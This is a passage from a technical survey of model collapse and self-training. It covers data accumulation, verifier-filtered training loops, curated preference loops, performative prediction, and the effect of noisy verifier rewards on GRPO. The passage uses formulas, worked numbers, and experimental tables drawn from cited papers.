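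They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, which lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts real text) from 115 to 34. Each later generation was trained on continuations written by the previous one, and predictions of real text got worse over the generations. The models increasingly wrote text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some text that it would almost never have written. When a random 10% of the original data was kept in each generation's training set, predictions got only slightly worse.

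The experiment does not isolate sampling noise, though, because the models generated text with beam search. Beam search looks for likely continuations instead of drawing at random, which probably caused some of the loss of variety by itself.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some definitions count any increase in error, while others count only an increase without limit, so researchers can disagree about whether the same curve shows a collapse. They also object that many of the alarming results assume developers delete all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic for pretraining on web text. That assumption is more realistic for self-training, where GRPO normally discards each batch after using it.

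### Keeping the old data

If each model instead trains on all the data so far, including the original real data, the error stays bounded without larger batches. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression. In round $i$, the newest batch is a fraction $1/i$ of the training set, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ times the first model's squared error, instead of the full amount. These terms never sum to more than $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, so the final squared error is at most about 64% higher than the first model's, however many rounds follow.

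The same calculation applies to the one-parameter example. The table shows the variance under four ways of handling data, each starting with 100 real samples.

| Data used in each fit | After 10 fits | After 100 fits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest batch, always 100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | none |
| Newest batch, growing as $100t$ | 0.029 | 0.052 | none |
| Newest batch, growing as $100t^2$ | 0.0155 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |
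| All data so far, adding 100 per round | 0.0155 | 0.0163 | 0.0164 |

The last two policies give identical variances, but over 100 fits the growing batches require 33.8 million samples and accumulation requires 10,000. The size of the training set is not the whole explanation. In the second row, the training sets are as large as the accumulated ones but contain only the latest model's outputs, and the error still grows logarithmically.

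Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on simple children's stories. When generated stories replaced the old data, the test loss rose with each round. When the data accumulated, the loss stayed level or fell. When the replacement sets were made as large as the accumulated ones, the loss still rose, but more slowly. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates images of faces, where the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared.

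*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the $\pi^2/6$ result beyond linear regression, but only for a fixed number of rounds as the sample size goes to infinity. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, remove that restriction. They study maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. The loop starts with $n$ real samples and adds $n$ generated ones in each round. Under their assumptions, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

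$$\|\hat\theta_T - \theta^*\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(4d/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $C$ is a constant. The number of rounds $T$ doesn't appear in the bound. It matters only through a mild condition that $n$ exceed a power of $\log T$, so the result holds even when real data are a vanishing share of the total. As $n$ grows, the estimate approaches the truth, which is what consistency means here. More rounds at the same $n$ do not bring it any closer.

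The most important assumption is smoothness, meaning that a small change in the parameters makes only a small change in the distribution. Barzilai and Shamir construct non-smooth families of distributions for which accumulation fails. In one, the first model is almost certainly an excellent fit, but it occasionally generates a point outside the true range. The family allows very narrow spikes, so the second model can put one on that stray point and make it extremely probable. The second model then ends up far from the true distribution with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows. The construction is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately.

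*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in synthetic data generally harms a model unless the synthetic share goes to zero. This is compatible with the results above because its synthetic data come from a distribution that differs from the real one by a fixed amount, however much data there is. In Barzilai and Shamir's loop, the difference comes from sampling noise and shrinks as $n$ grows. Accumulation therefore controls noise but doesn't remove a persistent bias in the generated data.

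### How a filter pulls the model toward the verifier

A verifier can supply the pull that a bare loop lacks. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, add one to a linear regression loop. Real data follow $y = x^\top\theta^* + \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The model generates values of $y$ from its current estimate of $\theta^*$, and the verifier accepts a pair $(x,y)$ if

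$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c.$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the verifier's centre, the parameters it treats as correct, and the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^*$ is its bias. The radius $r$ sets how strict the verifier is, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The model has no access to $\theta_c$ or $r$ and refits only on the accepted pairs.

In one dimension, this means that the verifier accepts numbers in an interval $[a,b]$ with centre $c$. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the model's estimate is to the right of the centre. The interval then cuts off more of the right tail than the left, so the average of the accepted samples is closer to $c$ than the estimate was. Without sampling noise, an estimate $x$ would move to

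$$T(x) = x + \mathbb{E}[Z \mid a - x \le Z \le b - x],$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The slope of $T$ equals the variance of the accepted samples. Truncation always makes this less than 1, so each round shrinks the distance to the centre by at least a constant factor, $\rho$.

Even a lenient filter has a noticeable effect. An interval extending 2.08 standard deviations on either side of its centre rejects only about 4% of the outputs of a model at the centre, but it gives $\rho = 0.8$. Narrowing it to one standard deviation on either side lowers $\rho$ to 0.29. The stricter filter brings the model to the same centre faster.

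### One round can help when many rounds hurt

Yi and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 gives the error after one round. In one dimension, with $n_0$ real samples and $n_1$ accepted generated ones, the expected squared error is approximately

$$\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2 + m_1m_3}{n_0}.$$

The constants $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ describe the samples from the true distribution that pass the filter. $m_1$ is the average of their deviations from the true mean, $m_2$ is their variance, and $m_3$ is their third central moment, which measures asymmetry. The first term is sampling noise from the new data, the second is the bias that the filter introduces, and the third is mostly what remains of the original model's error after the filter has reduced it. If the verifier is unbiased, $m_1$ and $m_3$ are zero.

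With 100 real samples, the original model's expected squared error is 0.01. With $\rho = 0.8$ and 10,000 accepted samples, an unbiased verifier reduces the error to about 0.0065 in one round. Almost all of that is left over from the original error, so even infinitely many generated samples in that round would barely reduce it, and further improvement requires more rounds.

If the verifier's centre is a distance $\Delta$ from the truth, one round adds about $0.04\Delta^2$ to the error, and the round is still worthwhile if $\Delta$ is below about 0.3. If the first model instead had 10,000 real samples, its error would be 0.0001. The limit on $\Delta$ would then be about 0.03 even with unlimited accepted samples, so a verifier that helps a weak model can harm a strong one.

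Theorem 4.1 covers many rounds. In the one-dimensional case,

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat\theta_k - c)^2 \le \rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}(\hat\theta_0 - c)^2 + \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{\rho^{2(k-j)-1}}{n_j}.$$

The effects of the starting point and of each round's noise shrink geometrically. If the sample size grows without limit, the estimate converges to $c$, which is the true value only if the verifier is unbiased.

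With $\rho = 0.8$ and 100 accepted samples per round, the noise term settles at $0.8/(100 \times 0.36)$, or 0.022. The unfiltered loop exceeds that variance by its third fit. However, 0.022 is still more than twice the error of the original model, so 100 samples per round would be too few even with a perfect verifier. Using 10,000 lowers the noise to 0.00022 but does not reduce the verifier's bias. If the centre is 0.2 from the truth, the loop ends with a squared bias of 0.04 at either sample size.

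The next table combines bias and noise into the expected squared distance from the truth, with 10,000 accepted samples per round and $\rho$ treated as exactly 0.8 everywhere.

| Rounds | Unbiased verifier | Centre off by 0.05 | Centre off by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0066 | 0.0081 |
| 2 | 0.0042 | 0.0046 | 0.0094 |
| 5 | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.0194 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 0.0322 |
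| Limit | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 0.0402 |

With a bias of 0.2, the model is best after one round and ends up four times worse than it started. The final model is better than the original only if the bias is below about 0.1.

A bias of this size would be hard to notice by running the verifier on real data. The unbiased filter accepts 96.2% of real samples, and the filter with a bias of 0.2 accepts 95.8%. The true mean is also well inside both acceptance intervals. The harm comes from the biased filter rejecting slightly more samples on one side than on the other, an asymmetry that the loop compounds.

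Convergence also requires the filter to reject outputs that are too high as well as those that are too low. Yi and colleagues show that if a filter rejects only numbers below some threshold, the estimate has no fixed point and grows without limit. Each round removes part of the lower tail, so the average keeps rising. Many practical scores are one-sided, since a grader rarely rejects an answer for scoring too high.

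### Experiments with filtered loops

Yi and colleagues first checked the theory in simulated regressions with eight parameters, 100 real samples and 800 generated ones. The combinations of verifier bias and strictness for which one round helped closely matched the predictions. They then ran 60 rounds while increasing the sample size from 100 to 5,500. When the verifier's centre was a distance of 1 from the truth, the estimate converged to that centre, and it converged faster when the verifier was stricter. With an unbiased verifier, the filtered loop consistently did better than unfiltered ones. These simulations follow the theorem's assumptions, so they mainly show that the approximations are accurate.

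A more demanding test used MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. An image generator started with only 500 real images. The verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each digit, every round kept the 10% of generated images that the verifier rated most realistic. Yi and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. After 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the best model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on those images. Without a filter, image quality deteriorated severely, and with weaker verifiers it levelled off early or got worse.

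The improvement depended on the verifier being trained on 120 times as many real images as the generator. When the generator also started with all 60,000 images, filtering prevented collapse but no longer improved FID. The loop therefore improved the generator by transferring information from the verifier that the generator's own training data lacked. An answer key can play the same role for a language model, because it contains information the model lacks.

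Yi and colleagues' most relevant result for growing batches uses a second measure, a loss based on the probability the model assigns to real test images. They compared three schedules, which added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 samples per round. The larger schedules improved the loss faster at first, but under all three it reached its best value after roughly 10 to 15 rounds and then got worse, ending near 111 after 50 rounds. A generator trained on all the real images scored 92.12. As Theorem 4.1 predicts, sample size affected how quickly the loss changed but had little effect on its final value.

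FID kept improving while this loss got worse. The verifier favored sharp, realistic images but could not reward variety, so the model's images became more realistic while representing less of the full range of digits. The result matches the theory only qualitatively, because keeping the top 10% is a ranking rather than a fixed acceptance region, and a neural network has no single "true" parameter vector from which to measure the verifier's bias.

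The third experiment used a language model with 135 million parameters to summarize news articles from the XSUM data set. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 12.5% of the training articles. In each of 15 rounds, the model summarized the training articles, and the filter kept the 12.5% of summaries with the highest ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with human-written references. The model's ROUGE-1 score on test articles rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Without the filter, the score fluctuated around its starting value.

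This supports the claim that filtering helps but provides little evidence about biased verifiers. The filter had access to the human references and used the same score as the final test, so by that measure it had no bias to pass on, and the plateau must have had some other cause. The unfiltered loop also did not collapse within 15 rounds. The models always chose the most likely next word, so the experiment did not include the random sampling that the theory describes.

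### Curation and the loss of diversity

In Yi and colleagues' regression model, the loop re-estimates the parameters but always uses the original noise variance, so the model cannot lose variety. When $\rho = 0.8$, the accepted samples have at most 80% of the original variance, so a loop that also re-estimated the variance would lose variety.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, allow the whole distribution to change. Their loop resembles an image website on which users see several versions of a picture and choose one, and the next model trains on the chosen pictures. From $K$ outputs, the user chooses output $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. As $K$ grows, one round of retraining approaches

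$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}.$$

After $t$ rounds, the probability of an output is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. If two kinds of output start out equally common, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the first makes up 73% of the pair after 10 rounds and 99.3% after 50. Even a small difference in reward therefore eliminates the lower-reward kind if the loop runs long enough.

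The formula also links the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model. Running the curated loop for $t$ rounds gives the same result as solving that problem with $\beta = 1/t$, so each additional round weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

For any $K$ of at least 2, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises by at least

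$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}}$$

per round, where $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model can reach. Progress stops only when all outputs have the same reward. If the original model gives the top-reward outputs some positive probability, the loop converges to the original distribution restricted to those outputs.

The analysis assumes unlimited samples, so only selection changes the distribution. Selection removes every output below the top reward and leaves the proportions among the top outputs unchanged. With finite samples, those proportions would drift randomly, as they do without a verifier. A self-training loop can therefore lose correct solutions because they score slightly lower, and can lose rare top-scoring solutions by chance.

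In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, each round generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, almost all the generated images were airplanes within ten rounds. In a second run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. Although this reward wasn't tied to a particular class, the proportions still became uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing real images into the training data kept the classes roughly balanced, while the reward rose and then leveled off.

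Guaranteeing that the model stays near its starting distribution takes a lot of reference data. In Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, the curated share of the training data must be below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of samples a user chooses from. With four images, that is less than 25%. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not protect a loop from deliberately corrupted preference labels.

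The curators' preferences may change too. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study curators who gradually come to prefer what the model shows them. If the model trains only on curated outputs, it ends up producing a single output, which depends on what had an advantage at the start. If every round also includes enough reference data, the loop has only one possible end state, wherever it starts.

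### A stable model need not be the best one

The theory of *performative prediction* deals with models that influence the data they later learn from. A traffic forecast, for example, changes which roads people take. Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes a stable model from an optimal one:

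$$\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta_S)\big), \qquad \theta_O = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Risk}\big(\theta, D(\theta)\big).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each candidate is tested on the data that candidate would produce.

According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Here $\gamma$ is the strong convexity of the loss, $\beta$ measures its smoothness, and $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit. The one-dimensional filter meets this condition because the loss $\tfrac12(z-\theta)^2$ has $\gamma = \beta = 1$, and $\varepsilon$ equals the contraction factor, 0.8. Without a filter, $\varepsilon$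 would be 1 and the guarantee would fail. Every value of $\theta$ would then be stable, which is why the unfiltered loop drifts.

Stable and optimal points are close together when the data respond only weakly to the model, but they can be far apart when the response is stronger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable point has the highest possible loss once the model's effect on the data is taken into account. This happens when $\varepsilon$ is greater than $\gamma/(2\beta)$, a range that includes cases where retraining is guaranteed to converge.

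The filter with $\rho = 0.8$ is in that range. At the verifier's centre, the model's mean squared error on its own accepted outputs is 0.80. The error falls to 0.70 at a point 1.2 standard deviations away, because the interval excludes more of the outputs far from the model's estimate. Retraining would pull a model at that point back to the centre, even though it would fit its own data less well there.

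The optimal point in this theory isn't necessarily what the overseer wants either. When a language model trains on its own unfiltered outputs, the usual loss is the average of $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over those outputs. This average is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its outputs are. It is lowest when the policy always gives the same output, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer is both stable and optimal by this standard.

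## Do random verifier mistakes average out?

A filtered self-training loop moves the policy toward the outputs its verifier accepts most often. If the verifier is better than chance, random mistakes don't change which outputs those are, but they weaken the learning signal. A run with a limited budget may therefore never catch up to where it would have been without them.

### How much of the signal survives

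Write $\rho^+$ for the false positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false negative rate. If errors are random, a wrong output passes with probability $\rho^+$ and a correct one with probability $1-\rho^-$. The average verdict on an output therefore depends on the overseer's verdict $r^*$ as follows:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

The factor $J$ is *Youden's J*, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Averaging over all prompts and outputs gives

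$$V(\pi) = \rho^+ + J\,O(\pi), \qquad \nabla V = J\,\nabla O.$$

If $J$ is positive, the policy that maximizes the verifier's score also maximizes the overseer's. Suppose 10% of wrong outputs pass and 20% of correct ones fail, so $J = 0.7$. If a policy improves from 25% to 35% correct, its acceptance rate rises from 27.5% to 34.5%, or 7 points instead of 10. False positives add a constant to every policy's score, and this constant drops out when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward.

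The factor is exactly $J$ for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, derive the factor $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the correct and the noisy verdicts.

Error rates may also vary between prompts, which gives each prompt its own $J$. If every $J$ is positive, the best answer to each prompt stays the same. But a model that shares parameters across prompts will learn more from the prompts the verifier judges reliably, and it will unlearn correct answers to any prompt whose $J$ is negative, even if the average $J$ is positive.

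A weaker signal takes more samples to detect. Suppose a change to the policy raises its success rate from $s$ to $s + \Delta$. The acceptance rate rises by only $J\Delta$, while each verdict still has a variance of $m(1-m)$, where $m = \rho^+ + Js$ is the acceptance rate. The number of samples needed to detect the change is proportional to the variance divided by the squared difference, so compared with a perfect verifier it grows by a factor of

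$$\frac{m(1-m)}{J^2\,s(1-s)}.$$

With equal error rates and a success rate of 50%, this factor is exactly $1/J^2$. A verifier that flips 10% of verdicts then requires 1.6 times as many samples, and one that flips 40% requires 25 times as many. The noise floor changes in the same way, because dividing the noisy gradient by $J$ restores its average length but multiplies its variance by about $1/J^2$. A run that needed 100 samples per step to reach a given floor therefore needs about 2,500 when $J = 0.2$.

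On hard prompts, false positives increase the required sample size much more than false negatives do. If the policy succeeds 1% of the time, a 10% false positive rate multiplies the required sample size by 12, because most accepted outputs are wrong. A 10% false negative rate multiplies it by only 1.1.

### A model of GRPO with a noisy verifier

In *Rate or Fate?*, Ali Rad and colleagues work out what happens over a whole run. They consider one prompt and the probability $w$ that the policy answers it wrongly. Correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones by $J$, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the verdicts, $\sigma(w)$, so the average advantage of a correct output exceeds that of a wrong one by $J/\sigma(w)$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ lowers the log-odds of a wrong answer by $\eta\,w(1-w)\,J/\sigma(w)$. Converting log-odds back to a probability multiplies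 this by $w(1-w)$ again, which gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2, \qquad \sigma(w)^2 = m(1-m), \quad m = 1-\rho^- - Jw.$$

The equation describes the average path for small steps and large groups, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive when $w$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If $J > 0$, wrong answers die out, however noisy the verifier. If $J = 0$, the average update is zero and the policy only drifts with sampling noise. If $J < 0$, the policy's success rate falls toward zero. Rad and colleagues summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate" because noise changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

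The late stages depend on false negatives in particular. When $t$ is large,

$$w(t) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\rho^-(1-\rho^-)}}{\eta J\,t} \quad \text{if } \rho^- > 0, \qquad\qquad w(t) \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J\,t^2} \quad \text{if } \rho^- = 0.$$

With no false negatives, the verdicts become nearly unanimous as the policy improves. Their standard deviation shrinks, and dividing by it amplifies the little signal that remains. False negatives keep the verdicts varied even when every answer is right, so this amplification stops.

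As a result, noise does more than stretch out the training time by a constant factor. Rad and colleagues estimate that a run with $J = 0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a clean one. That is a fair approximation at middling success rates, but solving their equation for error rates of 10% each ($J = 0.8$) gives a growing penalty:

| Success rate, starting from 50% | Steps needed, relative to a perfect verifier |
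|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 times |
| 99% | 2.3 times |
| 99.9% | 6.1 times |

Dividing by $J$ would give 1.25 in every row. When the error rates are equal, the equation is symmetric around 50%, so the same multiples apply to climbing from 10%, 1% and 0.1% to 50%.

### Missing answers and winning answers

In this model, as in STaR, a policy that never answers a question correctly cannot learn to, because the right side of the equation is zero when $w = 1$, whatever the value of $J$. Rad and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that reinforcement learning mostly helps models give a correct answer on the first attempt, while the range of problems they can solve when given many attempts may shrink.

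A similar problem arises in practice when correct answers are very rare. If the policy succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no correct output, and with a perfect verifier those groups provide no signal. A verifier with a 10% false positive rate accepts at least one wrong output in 57% of such groups, and GRPO reinforces it. These updates point in random directions and should cancel over many groups, but they still change the policy before it produces a correct output.

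There is also competition among correct answers. Rad and colleagues group outputs into "modes", such as different methods for solving a problem. Let $y_i$ be mode $i$'s share of all correct outputs. Then

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = \kappa\,y_i\Big(y_i - \sum_j y_j^2\Big), \qquad \kappa = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w(1-w).$$

If two methods have shares of 60% and 40%, the sum of the squared shares is 0.52. The first method's share is above that, so it grows, and the second's is below it, so it shrinks. The policy uses the first method more often, so training reinforces it more often, and its lead widens until the other method disappears. The verifier's accuracy affects only how fast this happens.

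In the averaged equation, the correct method that is most common at the start always wins, and exact ties last forever. Real groups are finite, so each method's share fluctuates by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$ for groups of size $G$, like genetic drift in a small population. When two methods start nearly tied, chance in the first few hundred steps can decide which one survives, and later averaging does not reverse the outcome.

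Wrong answers do the opposite when $J$ is positive. The most common mistakes shrink fastest, which spreads the remaining probability evenly over many different mistakes. This slows learning because it lowers an extra factor in the full equation for $w$, the sum of squared shares within the correct and wrong groups. The factor is 2 with one correct method and one mistake, and 0.31 with four equally common correct methods and sixteen equally common mistakes.

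Winner-take-all behavior depends on the form of the update. If each step instead maximizes the advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, the update multiplies the probability of every correct method by the same factor. The correct methods then keep the same relative shares, as in the curated loop that Ferbach and colleagues analyzed.

### The coding experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, eight outputs per problem and 1,410 gradient steps. They checked each program with unit tests, then flipped the verdicts independently at chosen rates. They repeated every setting five times and measured the share of 594 validation problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8%.

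| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear, but the drop to almost zero at $J = -0.1$ is larger than expected from such a weak reversed signal. Rad and colleagues mention one possible reason, which is that the software gives zero reward to responses over the length limit. This adds false negatives if the failing model starts to write overlong responses.

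The experiment provides much less evidence about where noisy runs end up. Even with a perfect verifier, accuracy was still well below 100% after 1,410 steps, so the claim that all runs with positive $J$ reach the same endpoint is an extrapolation. The table does show that noise lowers accuracy under a fixed budget.

At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The gain over the original model was 1.8 points with only false positives and 3.2 with only false negatives. Rad and colleagues cite the late-time rates in support of this finding, but those rates imply the reverse, since learning is eventually faster with only false positives. The equation does agree with the experiment at low success rates. For a policy that succeeds 12.8% of the time, it predicts that learning starts 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives. Above a success rate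 of 50%, it predicts faster learning with only false positives, for any $J$ between 0 and 1.

This switch may explain a contrary result in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, where accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. The experiment used smaller Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The equation predicts this result if the models solved more than half of these easier problems for much of the run. Advice about which kind of error to avoid should therefore depend on how hard the training problems are for the model.

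### Why do similar error rates give such different results?

Published results on random flips range from almost no harm to a collapse in training. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied reward noise that reverses the verdicts on all outputs to a question. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without noise. At 50% it did not learn, as the theory predicts for $J = 0$. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the theory predicts slower learning at that rate, where $J = 0.4$.

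El Mansouri and colleagues flipped the verdicts on individual outputs and trained with Dr. GRPO. Their losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points:

| Model and test | $J$ | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.7 | 65.69 | 59.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 65.69 | 34.98 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 0.1 | 74.33 | 48.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.76 | 52.56 |
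| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 0.3 | 52.24 | 24.87 |

Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the verifier's verdicts on a whole group of outputs did less damage than flipping individual verdicts at the same rate, which may explain part of the difference from Lv's result.

#### Choice of model

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards, with $J = 0$, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping amplifies behaviors the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Another is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model's high MATH-500 score after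 training with noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence that the noise averaged out.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* links a model's tolerance for noisy rewards to whether its reasoning steps support its answers before reinforcement learning begins. Llama models reached their maximum training reward quickly, often through reasoning that didn't justify the answer, and improved less on new problems. A Llama model that had failed to learn from noisy rewards could do so after it was first fine-tuned on explicit reasoning traces, but not after fine-tuning on final solutions alone. The noise in that study came from fixed wrong answer keys, so the explanation may not fully apply to rewards flipped at random.

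Model family alone cannot explain the results, because El Mansouri and colleagues found the reverse pattern on MATH. At $J = 0.3$, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points. Differences of a point or two mean little, because they used a fixed random seed and Llama scored slightly higher at $J = 0.3$ than at $J = 0.7$.

#### A fixed budget

"Rate, not fate" applies to unlimited training, but El Mansouri and colleagues stopped every GSM8K run after ten passes through the data, or about 1,170 updates, with five outputs per problem. At $J = 0.1$ the average signal is a tenth of its normal size, and matching the precision of a clean run would take roughly a hundred times as many samples, so a large loss is unsurprising in runs this short.

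But more computation does not always help. In the GSM8K experiments with Qwen2.5, drawing more outputs per problem gave sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap between noisy and clean training. This is evidence that computation can't replace an accurate verifier, but it does not directly test the endpoint the theory predicts. Larger groups make each update more precise without making the average update larger, so a run may still need more steps.

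El Mansouri and colleagues ran their main experiments without GRPO's ratio clipping. In a shorter, 50-step test on Llama-3.2-1B, restoring standard clipping raised the accuracy of noisy runs by about 6 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. The test included no noise-free runs, so it does not show whether clipping protects against noise specifically or improves training in general.

#### A penalty for leaving the original model

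The drift penalty in GRPO's objective, or *KL penalty*, is a coefficient $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is usually the original model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the policy matches the original model and grows as the two move apart, so the policy improves only until the extra reward no longer makes up for the extra penalty on divergence. Noise reduces the reward for being right but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the policy stays closer to the original model.

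El Mansouri and colleagues analyze an idealized loop in which every round maximizes the penalized objective exactly. Their result takes a simple form in log-odds. If $s$ is the new success rate on a prompt and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original one,

$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} = \log\frac{s_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-s_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\tilde\sigma},$$

where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy verdicts in the previous round. They prove that the success rate always stays above the original but settles at a strictly lower level than it would without noise. Rad and colleagues also find a single stable equilibrium. It is better than the original model when $J > 0$, equal to it when $J = 0$ and worse when $J < 0$.

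Without the division by $\tilde\sigma$, as in Dr. GRPO, the last term is just $J/\beta$, so noise does change the final success rate. For a prompt with an original success rate of 25% and a strong penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, the success rate settles at 71% with a perfect verifier and 43% with $J = 0.4$. Further training doesn't close that gap.

Gupta and Joshi cite this equilibrium as one reason the large losses need not contradict the theory, but the formula suggests that it explains only a small part of them. El Mansouri and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$. With a penalty that weak, a prompt the model initially solves 25% of the time would settle at 99.99% even with $J = 0.1$, so the penalty would matter only for prompts the original model almost never solves. For most prompts, the limited budget and the noise in each update are more likely causes of the losses.

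### Correcting for known error rates

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to correct for a verifier's error rates when the engineer knows them.

The *backward correction* replaces each verdict with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

The corrected reward averages exactly $r^*$. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted output receives 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. With rates of 40% and 50%, the values are 6 and −4, so individual rewards are very noisy even though the average is still correct.

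The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. One set of weights that works is $\rho^-$ for an accepted output and $-(1-\rho^-)$ for a rejected one. A correct output then has an average weight of

$$(1-\rho^-)\,\rho^- - \rho^-(1-\rho^-) = 0,$$

and a wrong one has an average weight of $-J$. Training therefore pushes down wrong outputs and on average leaves correct ones alone, which points in the same direction as the clean gradient. Because there is no division by $J$, the weights never become very large. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small model for a second opinion.

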